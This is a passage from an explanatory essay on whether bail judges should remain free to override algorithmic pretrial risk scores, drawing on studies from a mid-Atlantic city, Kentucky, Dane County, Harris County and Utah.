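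Overriding a tool takes extra time, which can penalise judges in China and also matters in US bail courts. Hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally last less than five minutes, so a judge who spent three minutes writing reasons for an override would lengthen the hearing by more than half. But many Kentucky judges departed even though they had to give reasons, so requiring a short explanation may not deter judges much.

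### Whether judges should stay free to override

The mid-Atlantic results are a serious challenge to letting judges override risk scores freely. The researchers estimate that if the judges had kept their release rates but followed the algorithm's ranking, there would have been about 300 fewer incidents of misconduct a year. Defendants who stay in jail because a judge misjudged their risk also have little reason to value judicial independence. The Kentucky findings suggest that discretion can add racial bias as well.

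One argument against making a risk score's recommendation binding is that the law gives the decision to a judge, often with instructions to consider factors the score doesn't cover. Wisconsin law, for example, directed judges to consider a defendant's ties to the community. A recommendation also includes a policy choice about how much risk to accept, and making it binding would transfer that choice to whoever set the formula. In Dane County, binding recommendations would have led to more cash bail and more errors.

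*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people see decisions by machines as less fair than those by human judges. In its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, human review of the algorithm's recommendation could close that gap. A court whose judges accept every recommendation might therefore gain public trust for a review that rarely happens.

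Independence doesn't justify arbitrary decisions, though. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. The federal judge ruled that the county's cash-bail system violated due process, and an appeals court affirmed the order because individual bail decisions were arbitrary in practice. The legal argument is also weaker in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is close to what the algorithm predicts.

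Another reply is that judges have information about a case that the tool lacks. The best 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic study used such information well, and a ban on overrides would stop them from acting on it. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, options that a choice between release and detention leaves out. Their decisions tended to be fairer as well as more accurate, with smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk.

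Utah may offer a clearer test of how useful this extra information is. In a randomised trial of the PSA in four counties there, judges decided from electronic files without a live hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from the trial and the materials that the judges saw, so it can examine nearly everything they had to go on.

Courts can also improve overrides by giving judges feedback about groups of cases. A court could tell all its bail judges that an out-of-state address predicts little, or that they should consider a defendant's finances before setting cash bail. Data from these cases can also improve the tool. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the Dane County trial to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that would remain transparent.

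Angelova and colleagues also raise the possibility of constraining the least skilled judges. But they consider their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to identify each one's performance reliably, so their method can't yet support this fairly. Override rates aren't a reliable substitute, since they had no statistically significant relationship with skill. A court that disciplined the judges who overrode most often could therefore punish some of its best judges and miss some of its worst.
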